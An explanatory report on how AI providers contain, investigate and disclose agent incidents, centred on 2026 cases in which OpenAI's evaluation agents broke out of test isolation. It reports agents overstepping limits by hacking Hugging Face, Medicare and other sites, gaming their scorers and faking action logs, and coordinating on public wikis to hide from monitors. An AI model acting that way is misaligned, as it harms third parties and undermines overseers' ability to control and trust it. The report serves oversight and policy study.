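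O'Brien and colleagues advise companies to settle in advance who may restrict a model, and who takes over if that person is unavailable. One of their examples is Toyota's Andon cord, which any production line worker can pull to stop the line. Amazon gives customer support staff a similar power to withdraw a faulty product from sale. Automatic stops suit harm that happens faster than people can react, but staff must also be able to act when no preset threshold has been crossed.

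### Containment short of shutdown

O'Brien and colleagues describe five kinds of restriction for containing an incident, which a provider could apply to a booking agent as follows:

- **Users:** block the accounts involved, or serve only customers on an approved list.
- **Frequency:** limit how many bookings each account can make in an hour.
- **Capabilities:** filter the agent's output or limit how long it can work unaided.
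- **Uses:** take away its payment tool, or forbid it to handle medical travel.
- **Shutdown:** withdraw the model until the provider has repaired it.

A model is easiest to shut down before anyone relies on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, so few other products depended on either. If an ambulance service relies on an agent, people could die if the provider withdraws it. The provider and such customers should agree on a fallback, such as an older model or human operators, and their contract should allow the provider to impose restrictions.

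Limiting a dangerous model to trusted customers can also fail, because attackers could break into those customers' accounts. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a company considers this option and rejects it for that reason.

### Evidence, repair and restart

Rebuilding a server or deleting an agent's memory can destroy the evidence of what went wrong, so staff should copy the records first. Ezell and colleagues specify what an investigator needs. If a booking agent has paid the wrong hotel, this would include:

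- the system prompt, the user's request and the web pages the agent read
- the model's written reasoning and each action, with times
- the exact version and settings of the model, and a list of recent changes to it
- the state of each tool before and after, such as the contents of a shopping basket, and whose credentials the agent used.

The researchers recommend keeping full logs for a default period and extending it if an investigation begins. Agents that can make purchases would justify a longer default. An incident report can omit private material, as long as investigators can obtain it on request.

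Repair should address the cause as well as the damage, and restarting an agent should require more evidence than stopping it. O'Brien and colleagues compare this to medical trials. When a participant in a Covid-19 vaccine trial fell ill, the company could pause the trial at once, but an independent safety board investigated before recommending whether to resume, and regulators reviewed the board's advice. This process can be slow, as it was for AstraZeneca, which needed approval from regulators in several countries. An AI company could use a simpler version in which any responder can pause a run, but someone outside the team that wants the results must approve the restart.

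### Hacking tests with the safeguards switched off

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in an internal OpenAI test, not working for customers. The test, ExploitGym, requires an agent to exploit a weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string of characters. An internal research model, which OpenAI did not intend to release, did most of the hacking. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part.

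To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking. The agents also lacked the system prompts and automatic review of actions that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI relied instead on isolating the agents. Each was supposed to work alone and without internet access, though all of them could install software through a shared internal service.

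### May and June: the early signs

On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note on the shared service asking other agents for a missing file. Others found such notes and replied, turning the service into an improvised message board. By 26 May, agents had used the service to reach the internet. OpenAI's investigation later found that on the same day, other agents used strangers' exposed login tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face.

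An internal team noticed some of the messages and forbidden internet use around that time. The information did not reach the leaders who later handled the July outage, at least not in a form that made its importance clear. OpenAI has not explained why.

A sound rule would have required the team to pause the run and tell the security staff, even though nobody had reported harm. Letting the run continue also affected the model, because training reinforced unauthorised communication. OpenAI found that the more serious kinds, such as sharing data, rose sharply during one of the training runs behind the research model. Agents that OpenAI trained during this period built another message board in July.

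On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator access to the shared service. The next day, a security tool detected scanning of the internal network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the service as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not have to stop.

The alarm had worked, and the responders had correctly identified much of what was happening. The report does not explain their advice, but they may have treated the alarm as a benign positive, since hacking was the purpose of the test. That would have been a mistake, because OpenAI had approved attacks on the software in the test but not on its own network.

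*When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) reports a similar criticism from Daniel Alabi, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois. Alabi said that OpenAI had relied on a judgment of the model's intent made at the start of the test. An agent can gain new abilities as it works, and Alabi thinks staff should reconsider whether to continue the task each time this happens.

A better rule would have made pausing the default once an agent left the limits of the test, and required senior approval to continue. The on-call staff could then have stopped the run without proving that it was dangerous. They would probably have lost a day or two of testing, and might have found the administrator access eight days sooner.

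### 4 to 7 July: a repaired server and a restart

The agents' activity overloaded the shared service, which failed late on 4 July. On 5 July responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had taken control of the service. They took it offline, saved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI then rebuilt the service, blocked the known weakness and reported it to the software's maker.

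This was a competent response to a compromised server, but the rebuild also cleared the message board, and the leaders in charge did not understand what the board had meant. The team that saw the messages in May and the responders who saw the board in June could have explained it to them. With a shared incident record, whoever had to approve the restart would have seen both groups' observations.

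Evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI had closed one route, but it had not established why its agents were looking for routes, and they still had access to a shared service. OpenAI then launched tens of thousands of agents. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again.

The decision to restart is the hardest to defend, because by then OpenAI knew that agents had taken over one of its systems. A sound rule would have required an explanation of the agents' behaviour and a small, closely watched trial before the restart. The trial would have needed to include the hardest tasks and long running times, because agents most often looked for a way out under those conditions.

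### 11 to 21 July: the intrusion and its discovery

Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, gained administrator-level access to a group of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face then locked the agents out.

OpenAI did not notice the intrusion as it happened. It had monitors for models' written reasoning but did not run them on these evaluations. The reasoning contained plenty that the monitors could have flagged. For example, one agent wrote that its attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and continued anyway. Switching off other safeguards was no reason to go without a monitor, because one that only observes need not distort a test of what a model can do.

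Critics argue that OpenAI's own rules already required it to do more. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026) reports that experts claimed in February that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. The agents in July reportedly worked independently for days, which makes it harder for OpenAI to give the same reply again.

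Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected. A company that runs thousands of hacking agents should also search its own logs when it hears of such an attack. If OpenAI had done so, it might have found the connection on 17 July instead of 20 July.

Meanwhile, agents had turned to OpenAI's own systems. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July a security tool raised an alarm about unusual use of the shared service's credentials. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. By then agents had read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, including some that belonged to the security tool. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also gained administrator access to part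 of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. The agents began reading the secrets at about 14:43, so a pause within an hour of the alarm could have prevented them from reading any.

On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, contacted the company and confirmed the link. It disclosed its role publicly on 21 July. Shutting down the research model took longer. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had stopped all work with that family of models, but found another version still running on 29 July. Responders could have avoided missing it with a complete list of where each model was running.

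Responders also have to clean up whatever the agents leave behind. On 19 July, a different internal model found key material left over from the earlier attacks and used it to regain administrator access.

### METR's independent investigation

OpenAI allowed two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board in July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, including more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours beforehand.

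Some agents assigned work to hundreds of others, and some gave up their own chance of completing a task to get information for the group. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. The investigators do not know why. Activity on the board then fell sharply, so the intrusion might have gone further if those runs had continued.

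The team had access to about 1,300 transcripts of individual runs, but only six days on OpenAI's premises. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the researchers had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. The model made errors that they did not catch for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they wrote that, apart from the removals they had noted, it took out nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

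The investigation also had a narrow scope. OpenAI chose the period it covered, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. The team did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its response or its plans for repair. METR's figures therefore independently support the account of what the agents did, but the public still depends on OpenAI for most information about what its staff knew and decided.

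The two accounts appear to conflict on one point. OpenAI wrote that no attempt it observed to falsify the record of an agent's actions had affected the logs its monitors and graders ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had successfully faked the results of some actions. These were small, easily spotted tests, and the two reports may be describing different sets of logs. Either way, OpenAI should explain the difference, and investigators should not rely on records that an agent can alter.

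### Why the agents did it

Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of agent incidents into three types, which the table applies to the Hugging Face case. They use "cognitive" as a label for observable errors, without assuming that an agent thinks like a person.

| Type of cause | What it covers | At OpenAI | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| **System** | Training, system prompts and the software around the model | Training rewarded some agents for probing infrastructure and cheating | Reward agents for stopping when a task is broken |
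| **Contextual** | The task, the tools and the information available | Some tasks were impossible, and agents shared a service with a route to the internet | Remove impossible tasks and give each agent a separate service |
| **Cognitive** | Errors in observing, understanding, deciding or acting | Agents misjudged how OpenAI would score them, and one accepted another's "GO" as permission | Train agents to distrust instructions from unverified sources |

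There is good evidence that the impossible tasks played a role. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%). Such tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

The agents' motive is less clear. OpenAI emphasises that they were looking for solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Many agents could already work out the hidden string they needed, but they expected a scorer to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version had no such check, so these agents could have submitted the string days earlier and passed. If Wijk and colleagues are right, hiding the solutions better would not have removed the motive for the attack.

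An investigator can test such explanations by rerunning the same model with one condition changed. This requires the exact version of the model, and OpenAI had locked the research model away so securely that neither METR nor OpenAI's own researchers could query it. That was sensible containment, but it left the investigators dependent on transcripts, and Ezell and colleagues point out that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached a decision. A company could keep one copy of the model on an isolated machine for such experiments.

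The three categories also leave out poor supervision and the influence of the organisation, which are both part of the aviation accident analysis method that inspired Ezell and colleagues. The categories focus instead on the agent and its surroundings. An investigator who used only those would explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face, but not why staff let the run continue on 27 June or restarted the tests on 7 July.

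### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI acknowledged in August that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". Its most important change concerns the most severe monitor alerts, which now page staff at any hour. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also defining which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve its restart.

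This rule might have changed the decision of 27 June, depending on how OpenAI would have graded that alert. The company gives crossing a critical security boundary as an example of a severe alert. But someone who believes that scanning a network is normal in a hacking test might grade the alert lower, so the written criteria need to cover approved tests that exceed their limits.

OpenAI now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitor's detection of this kind of behaviour. The new monitoring adds roughly 20% to computing costs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI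 is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

The company also paused reinforcement learning on models intended for release for two weeks. The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety* reports that it used the time to strengthen and attack its own research systems and to extend its monitoring. In mid-August many research projects were still on hold, including work on Astra, the model that now runs OpenAI's Dots agents. By 26 August some had slowly resumed, but the largest planned training run had not. Other measures were still unfinished, such as a tool to halt every evaluation of a given type and a system that ends a run if nobody answers a page.

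### What carries over to deployed agents

The incident is a poor guide to how often a customer's agent will attack somebody, because the research model was unusually persistent, its tasks required hacking, and some agents could work for much longer than OpenAI's products allow. In preliminary experiments after the incident, adding the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products made agents over 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym. A 100-fold reduction still leaves some risk. For example, behaviour that occurred in one test run in 50 would still occur in one in 5,000.

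Unplanned cooperation may also be a danger among customers' agents. They too share places where they can leave text, such as documents and code repositories, and Wijk and colleagues note that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. A provider that reviews each run separately could miss agents working together, just as one that reviews each account separately could miss a fraudster with 50 accounts.

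When responding to an incident, staff at any provider might explain away an alarm because it comes from an approved customer, fail to pass on what they have seen, or repair a damaged system without asking why the agent damaged it.

Responding to an incident involving a deployed agent would also be harder in some ways. OpenAI owned the machines, had the agents' full reasoning and could stop every run without interrupting a customer. When an agent is deployed, the deployer may control its tools, and the logs may not exist. Ezell and colleagues describe EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract a user's confidential data by sending a malicious email. Microsoft fixed it after researchers reported it. But the public information does not show whether Copilot treated the hidden instructions as the user's or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway, so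 outsiders cannot judge how well the fix addresses the cause.

### Stopping too often or too late

A company that stops work at every alarm will finish little, and its staff may start to dismiss alarms to keep projects on schedule. It may also fall behind competitors that stop less often. O'Brien and colleagues see this risk as a reason for industry-wide standards.

For internal tests, though, unnecessary pauses do fairly little harm. Suppose staff pause an evaluation for four hours whenever they cannot explain a severe alert, and only one pause in 100 prevents a serious intrusion. Preventing one intrusion would then take 400 hours of pauses, or about 17 days. OpenAI lost two weeks of training on the models it planned to release, and its largest run waited longer, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI attributes part of that delay to Astra's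 hacking ability, not to the incident. Even so, one late stop can delay a company's research as much as 100 early ones, without counting the harm to Hugging Face.

When a provider stops a deployed agent, much of the harm falls on customers. If a booking agent handles 10 million runs a day, a four-hour shutdown would interrupt about 1.7 million of them, some partway through a purchase. A provider that cannot explain an alarm about payments could instead pause only new payments for those four hours and let agents keep searching for flights and completing bookings that customers have already paid for.

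OpenAI eventually wants shutdown to be fully automatic for severe problems. This makes sense for a research run, where no customer is waiting for the result. In a public product, an attacker who learned how to trigger the shutdown could cut off every customer at once. Automatic stops should therefore be limited to single runs or accounts, and the provider should always have someone on duty who is authorized to order a wider shutdown.

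## Notifying victims, authorities and the public

In May 2026, agents that OpenAI was running internally began leaving messages for each other on DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language wiki about programming that anyone can edit. The agents were working on timed research tasks and used the wiki to exchange answers, as well as tips for cheating and hiding their behaviour from human monitors. *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) reports that a moderator noticed the messages on 2 June and removed them, but that the agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. The edits stopped on 22 June, then resumed briefly at the start of July.

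The public heard nothing until 4 September, when independent researchers who call themselves the Nightingale collective published their findings and Reuters reported on them. OpenAI then confirmed that the agents were its own.

### When OpenAI knew and whom it told

OpenAI's statement did not include the date when the company learned of the incident. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visitors connected with known OpenAI web addresses came to the wiki. The researchers concluded that employees had probably noticed the agents and shut them down, which would mean somebody at OpenAI knew in June. Reuters' sources said only that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks before September.

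Both accounts could be true. In the Hugging Face case, one team's observations in May did not properly reach the company's leaders. An engineer could similarly have stopped the wiki runs in June without anyone senior hearing about it until August.

The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report from OpenAI, but would not say when the report arrived. After the Hugging Face break-in, US Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan says the company refused to answer.

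Reuters also reported that some OpenAI investigators wanted to investigate the wider pattern of agent activity, but colleagues, including legal advisers, resisted. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. Willison calls this denial quite narrow, but he also finds a cover-up hard to explain because the evidence was on public websites.

OpenAI's main defence is that the wiki case was a different kind of event from the Hugging Face break-in. It had treated the break-in as a traditional security incident because it affected the security of OpenAI and others, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. It regarded the wiki case as misalignment, similar to cases it had already described in its research. OpenAI also said it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents, according to Gizmodo's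 *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*.

The distinction between security incidents and misalignment incidents is weaker than it looks. OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the break-in mainly as a security issue and later concluded that misaligned strategies had driven it. If one cause can produce both kinds of incident, the label a company picks in the first week is a poor basis for deciding whom to notify. A wiki moderator had to delete thousands of pages regardless of how OpenAI classified the incident.

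### Three reasons to tell somebody

A provider notifies victims so that they can protect themselves. The moderator needed to know which pages the agents had changed, whether the agents would come back and whom to contact at OpenAI. This information is much more useful within hours than after three months.

Regulators need to know about an incident so that they can investigate, warn others or order a company to stop. They can act on a rough early report, as long as the company corrects it later.

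A provider publishes an account of an incident so that others can learn from it. The Hugging Face disclosures in July, for example, prompted the Nightingale researchers to start looking for other agents on the internet, and the wiki case might still be unknown without those disclosures. A provider can delay publication until the victims have closed any security hole, but the account must then contain enough detail for outsiders to check it.

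Notifying one of these groups does not substitute for notifying the others. A confidential report to EU authorities in Brussels does not help a moderator in Germany clean up a wiki, and a blog post may never reach the person whose password an agent has copied.

### More sites in September

Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers kept finding new sites after the wiki report. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, lists several, including a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher and text-sharing pages where agents worked together on a question about cancer statistics in Iowa. Researcher Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI identified 18 sites that agents had used between May and July, according to The Express Tribune (2026). That article, based on Reuters' reporting,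 describes the activity as closer to spam than to hacking.

Spam can still hurt people. Agents requested one Vanderbilt University news page tens of thousands of times, and in doing so wrote a stranger's access key into a public log. The key's owner had no connection with OpenAI or the university's website, and would not have known to replace the key without a warning.

On 23 September, Transluce, a non-profit research lab, reported more serious findings. According to Kahn and Nolan (2026), in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*, Transluce found OpenAI's agents attacking Australian government websites, the US data platform Data USA and the University of New Mexico's digital library. The agents' tasks were unrelated to hacking, but they turned to it when they could not find the data they were looking for on public pages.

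| Target | What the agents did | Did they break in? |
|---|---|---|
| **DseWiki and similar open sites** | Posted messages and links | No, because the sites let anyone post |
| **FBI crime statistics** | Used other people's exposed keys to fetch public figures | No, but they got around limits on automated use |
| **Australian Medicare statistics portal** | Ran instructions on the server and retrieved non-public data | Yes |
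| **Australian Institute of Health and Welfare** | Tried to get non-public medical data | No |
| **A cryptocurrency exchange** | Tried to break in and trade | No |
| **Data USA, the University of New Mexico's library and a crime-statistics agency in New South Wales** | Attacked the sites, according to Transluce | Unclear |

Transluce linked the attacks on Data USA and the Australian health institute directly to the group of agents that attacked Hugging Face, so the evidence that these agents belonged to OpenAI is particularly good. It also found strong evidence of hacking attempts as early as March, weaker evidence from November 2025, and signs of activity until at least 16 September. OpenAI had announced stricter controls on 18 August, so if Transluce is right about the September activity, either those controls did not stop the agents or OpenAI had missed some of them.

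### An email to the wrong inbox

OpenAI was late to notify the victim in the Medicare case, doing so 83 days after the break-in. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the Australian government released to parliament. Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. The company told Services Australia on 10 September, at least 29 days after documenting the intrusion.

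OpenAI emailed its notice at 2.42 am to an address for tip-offs from the public. Agency staff first noticed it the following afternoon, during a routine check of the inbox. Security staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email. The prime minister criticised the delay, as Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*.

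The email was about a "security vulnerability" and reads much like the bug reports such an inbox normally receives. OpenAI did explain in it what the model had done, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. The company wrote that it had found no sign that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. But the model had needed no account or password to get in, so until the agency fixed the flaw, anyone else who discovered it could have gotten in too.

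Australia caused some of the delay. OpenAI also had reason to verify its findings before alarming a government, and reviewing billions of runs takes time, but these reasons don't explain the 29 days. A provider can send a first notice within two or three days of identifying a victim, mark it as preliminary and correct it later. It should also confirm that a person has read the notice. Services Australia's security centre operates around the clock, so a phone call would probably have reached the right people that morning.

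OpenAI has since notified dozens of affected organisations, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). It is sensibly starting with cases in which its models may have bypassed security controls, made a service unavailable or otherwise harmed a website. The company is also reviewing old runs month by month, backwards from July, so a victim from March may wait longest for a warning.

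The same review has found 53 instances in which agents posted images that OpenAI's users had provided to image-hosting sites, at unlisted links. OpenAI says it has had most of the material removed. Removal limits the harm, but the users also need to be told, because only they can judge what a stranger might have learned from the images.

### Finding out whose agent it was

Services Australia could not have complained to OpenAI in June, because it did not know that OpenAI was involved. A website's owner sees network addresses, account names and requests, none of which reliably identifies the model behind an agent. About half of the accounts on the German wiki had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", but anybody can choose such a name. The provider has detailed logs for every account but cannot tell which of its millions of runs upset a particular moderator.

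*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to trace an agent to the account running it. Suppose somebody's agent keeps making false reservations at a small hotel. The hotel reports this to an authorised body, such as the police or a hosting company's abuse team. That body has the hotel put a unique reference code in its next reply to the agent. When the agent reads the reply, the code enters the model's input and is recorded in the provider's logs. The authorised body then asks each provider to search its logs for the code, within a narrow window around that time. A match identifies the account, and the provider can warn its owner or stop the agent.

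The researchers call such a marker a canary. A code works well if the agent's operator is careless, but a criminal could have a program rewrite every message before the model sees it, which would destroy the code. To guard against this, the researchers hide the marker in the content's meaning. The hotel's replies might combine an impatient tone, a question about parking and frequent apologies. Rewording the replies would preserve these features, and removing them would also remove information the agent needs to carry on the conversation.

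Each property is common, so the provider must look for a combination. Suppose the authorised body secretly picks five properties, each of which appears by chance in 10% of conversations, and the provider reports any conversation with at least four. If the properties are independent, an unrelated conversation matches with probability 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵, or about 0.046%. Among 10,000 conversations in the time window, about five would match by accident. Requiring all five properties would reduce that to an average of 0.1, but the provider would miss the right conversation whenever its software failed to detect even one property.

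Evasion is difficult even for a criminal who knows all 30 properties. They can form 142,506 different sets of five, and to be certain of avoiding a match, the criminal would have to remove 27 of the 30 properties from everything the agent reads.

The researchers tested the method on 200,000 artificial conversations, on web pages and on a hacking agent attempting 15 practice challenges. The codes identified the right session almost perfectly when nobody tried to evade them, and the hidden properties held up against attempts to remove them. The method may do less well on a provider's live traffic, because the test conversations were artificial and the hacking agent ran on a small model.

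It also has limits that better software would not remove. The agent has to come back, or go somewhere the authorised body can predict. If the operator runs the model on private computers, there is no provider's log to search. The provider must also be honest, and in the wiki case OpenAI was both the provider and the operator. A moderator's code on a wiki page in early June could have led OpenAI to the runs responsible, but only if the company had been willing to look and to report what it found.

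The search poses considerable privacy risks. It requires logs that link each run to an account, which conflicts with no-retention terms. Accidental matches would put innocent customers under suspicion. A government could also abuse the method, for example by planting a phrase on an opposition website and asking providers whose agents had read it.

Chocron and colleagues include some protection. The provider runs the search internally, shows outsiders no unrelated conversations, accepts only authorised requests and keeps a record of each one. But it keeps the request secret from the account's owner, who therefore cannot contest it. A provider could reasonably stop a harmful agent based on a match, after checking the run. But it should require a court order before giving the owner's name to anyone else, and it should tell the owner about the request once secrecy no longer serves an investigation.

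### What the law requires

The main AI laws in Europe and the United States cover reporting to authorities. The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. A voluntary code of practice gives more detail on the duties for general-purpose models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of the most capable models.

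| Rule | Trigger | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Do near misses count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act, Article 55** | A serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | The model's provider | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | No |
| **EU code of practice** | The same | Providers that have signed the code | The same | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | No |
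| **EU AI Act, Article 73** | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | The system's provider | The national market surveillance authority where it happened | 15 days at most, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | No |
| **California, SB 53** | A critical safety incident | The model's developer | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if people are in imminent danger | Only some deception of the developer |
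| **New York, RAISE Act** | The same as in California | The model's developer | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | The same as in California |

Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026. Article 55 doesn't set a deadline in days, so the deadlines that news reports applied to the wiki case come from the code. Article 73 depends on the rules for high-risk systems, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those rules by up to 16 months. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

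Enforcement is at an early stage. California's attorney general is reportedly investigating the Hugging Face break-in, and 15 states have demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

None of the five rules requires a company to tell the victim or the public, but data-protection law sometimes does. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation that controls personal data generally has 72 hours to report a breach to the authorities, and must tell the people affected if the breach puts them at high risk. A breach can be accidental loss of data as well as theft. The posting of users' images could therefore fall under this law if any of the people concerned were in Europe, even though it fits poorly under the AI rules.

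### Events that fall outside every rule

The wiki case probably triggered none of the five reporting duties. The agents were not a high-risk system on the European market, so Article 73 did not apply. Article 55 and the code cover only serious harm, and The Next Web points out that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts does not clearly fit any of the code's categories. It is also debatable how far these duties apply to a model that a company uses only internally. OpenAI evidently reported the case to the Commission anyway, perhaps out of caution.

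The provisions on death and injury in California's law did not apply, because nobody had died or been injured. The deception clause comes closest, because the agents exchanged advice on hiding from monitors. But it covers only deception that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which would be hard to prove from messages about research questions. The RAISE Act was not yet in force. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed so far in the US would not cover such events.

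The AI incident-reporting rules also don't cover a deleted customer database like the one at PocketOS. Article 73 would not apply, because the coding agent was probably not a high-risk system. The loss of a small company's data is far below California's threshold for catastrophic damage of $1 billion or more than 50 deaths and serious injuries. Under Article 55, a permanent loss in Europe might count as serious harm to property, but PocketOS recovered its data within days. If the database had contained Europeans' personal details, data-protection law might have required PocketOS or its customers, but not the model's developer, to report the loss.

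The Medicare intrusion is a harder case. Because it was a real break-in, the code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches is the closest fit. If that deadline applied and the five days started no later than 12 August, OpenAI should have reported the intrusion by 17 August. But the report would have gone to the EU, and no rule in the table would have required OpenAI to tell Australia.

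A provider that does only what these laws require could therefore leave most victims uninformed. In its own policy, it should first consider whether someone outside the company could do something useful with the information. By that test, the wiki's moderator and Services Australia were both entitled to a prompt message.

### Should companies have to report more?

The best argument for wider reporting is that near misses often come before serious harm, and people can learn from them with much less damage done. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that incident reports matter more because general-purpose models may show unexpected abilities after release.

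The wiki case supports this. Whoever stopped the agents on 22 June had evidence that OpenAI's models were cooperating through outside websites and hiding it. Four days later, agents in the hacking test gained administrator access to OpenAI's shared service, and in July they broke into Hugging Face. A report in June might have led OpenAI to delay the hacking test. It might equally have been ignored, but other AI companies would at least have had a reason to check their own agents.

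**Authorities could receive more reports than they can handle.** If one provider handles 10 million runs a day and one in 100,000 is a near miss, that makes 36,500 reports a year. At two hours each, reading them would occupy about 40 full-time officials for that company alone. Chocron and colleagues describe a similar problem with reports of software flaws, which rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST processed nearly 42,000 of them in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but its backlog still grew and it had to start choosing which ones to process based on risk.

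This is a good argument against a separate report for every near miss, but a weak one against collecting the information. A provider could report serious harm and new kinds of behaviour individually, and send quarterly totals for the rest. Regulators could ask for a random sample of the cases behind those totals, which would make it harder for a company to hide something important in them.

**A report can become evidence in court.** If a company reports in June that its agents use stolen access keys, and an agent harms somebody with one in August, the victim's lawyer can show that the company knew. Some companies might therefore investigate less, to have less to report. Aviation partly avoids this problem. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential programme run by NASA can generally avoid a penalty for it, as long as it was not an accident or a crime.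 Legislators could similarly protect AI companies' near-miss reports. The protection should not cover incidents that harmed somebody, because victims need that evidence to claim compensation.

**Public reports can help attackers.** A detailed account of the Medicare intrusion would have helped criminals attack any other portal with the same flaw. Cybersecurity teams usually tell the victim everything immediately, allow time for repairs and then publish. The Australian documents show that officials worried OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready, so the company and the victim should agree on a publication date in their first call.

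OpenAI has published summaries of its agents' activity without naming the targets. This protects victims who have not finished their repairs, but if OpenAI has not yet identified a site as a target, its owner cannot tell from a summary that it was one. A provider could also publish the dates of the activity and the account names and network addresses its agents used. Site owners could then search their own logs for these details, which would tell criminals little.

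On 16 September OpenAI published a voluntary framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing misalignment, along with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. The framework, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, sets out which examples the company will report and what each report will contain. Fried and Sabin (2026) note in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that it also introduces an internal process for reporting safety issues. The staff who saw the first messages in May had no such process to use.

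A voluntary framework lets the company decide which incidents to report, and the company can drop it when the news is bad. It also puts honest companies at a disadvantage, since one that publishes six failures looks worse than a competitor that publishes none. Johnston wants legislators to expand existing laws so that the public learns of such incidents whichever company is responsible. A duty that applied to every large provider would remove much of the incentive to keep quiet. It would work best if outsiders could check the reports, because in September it was mostly volunteers who found the sites OpenAI had not disclosed.
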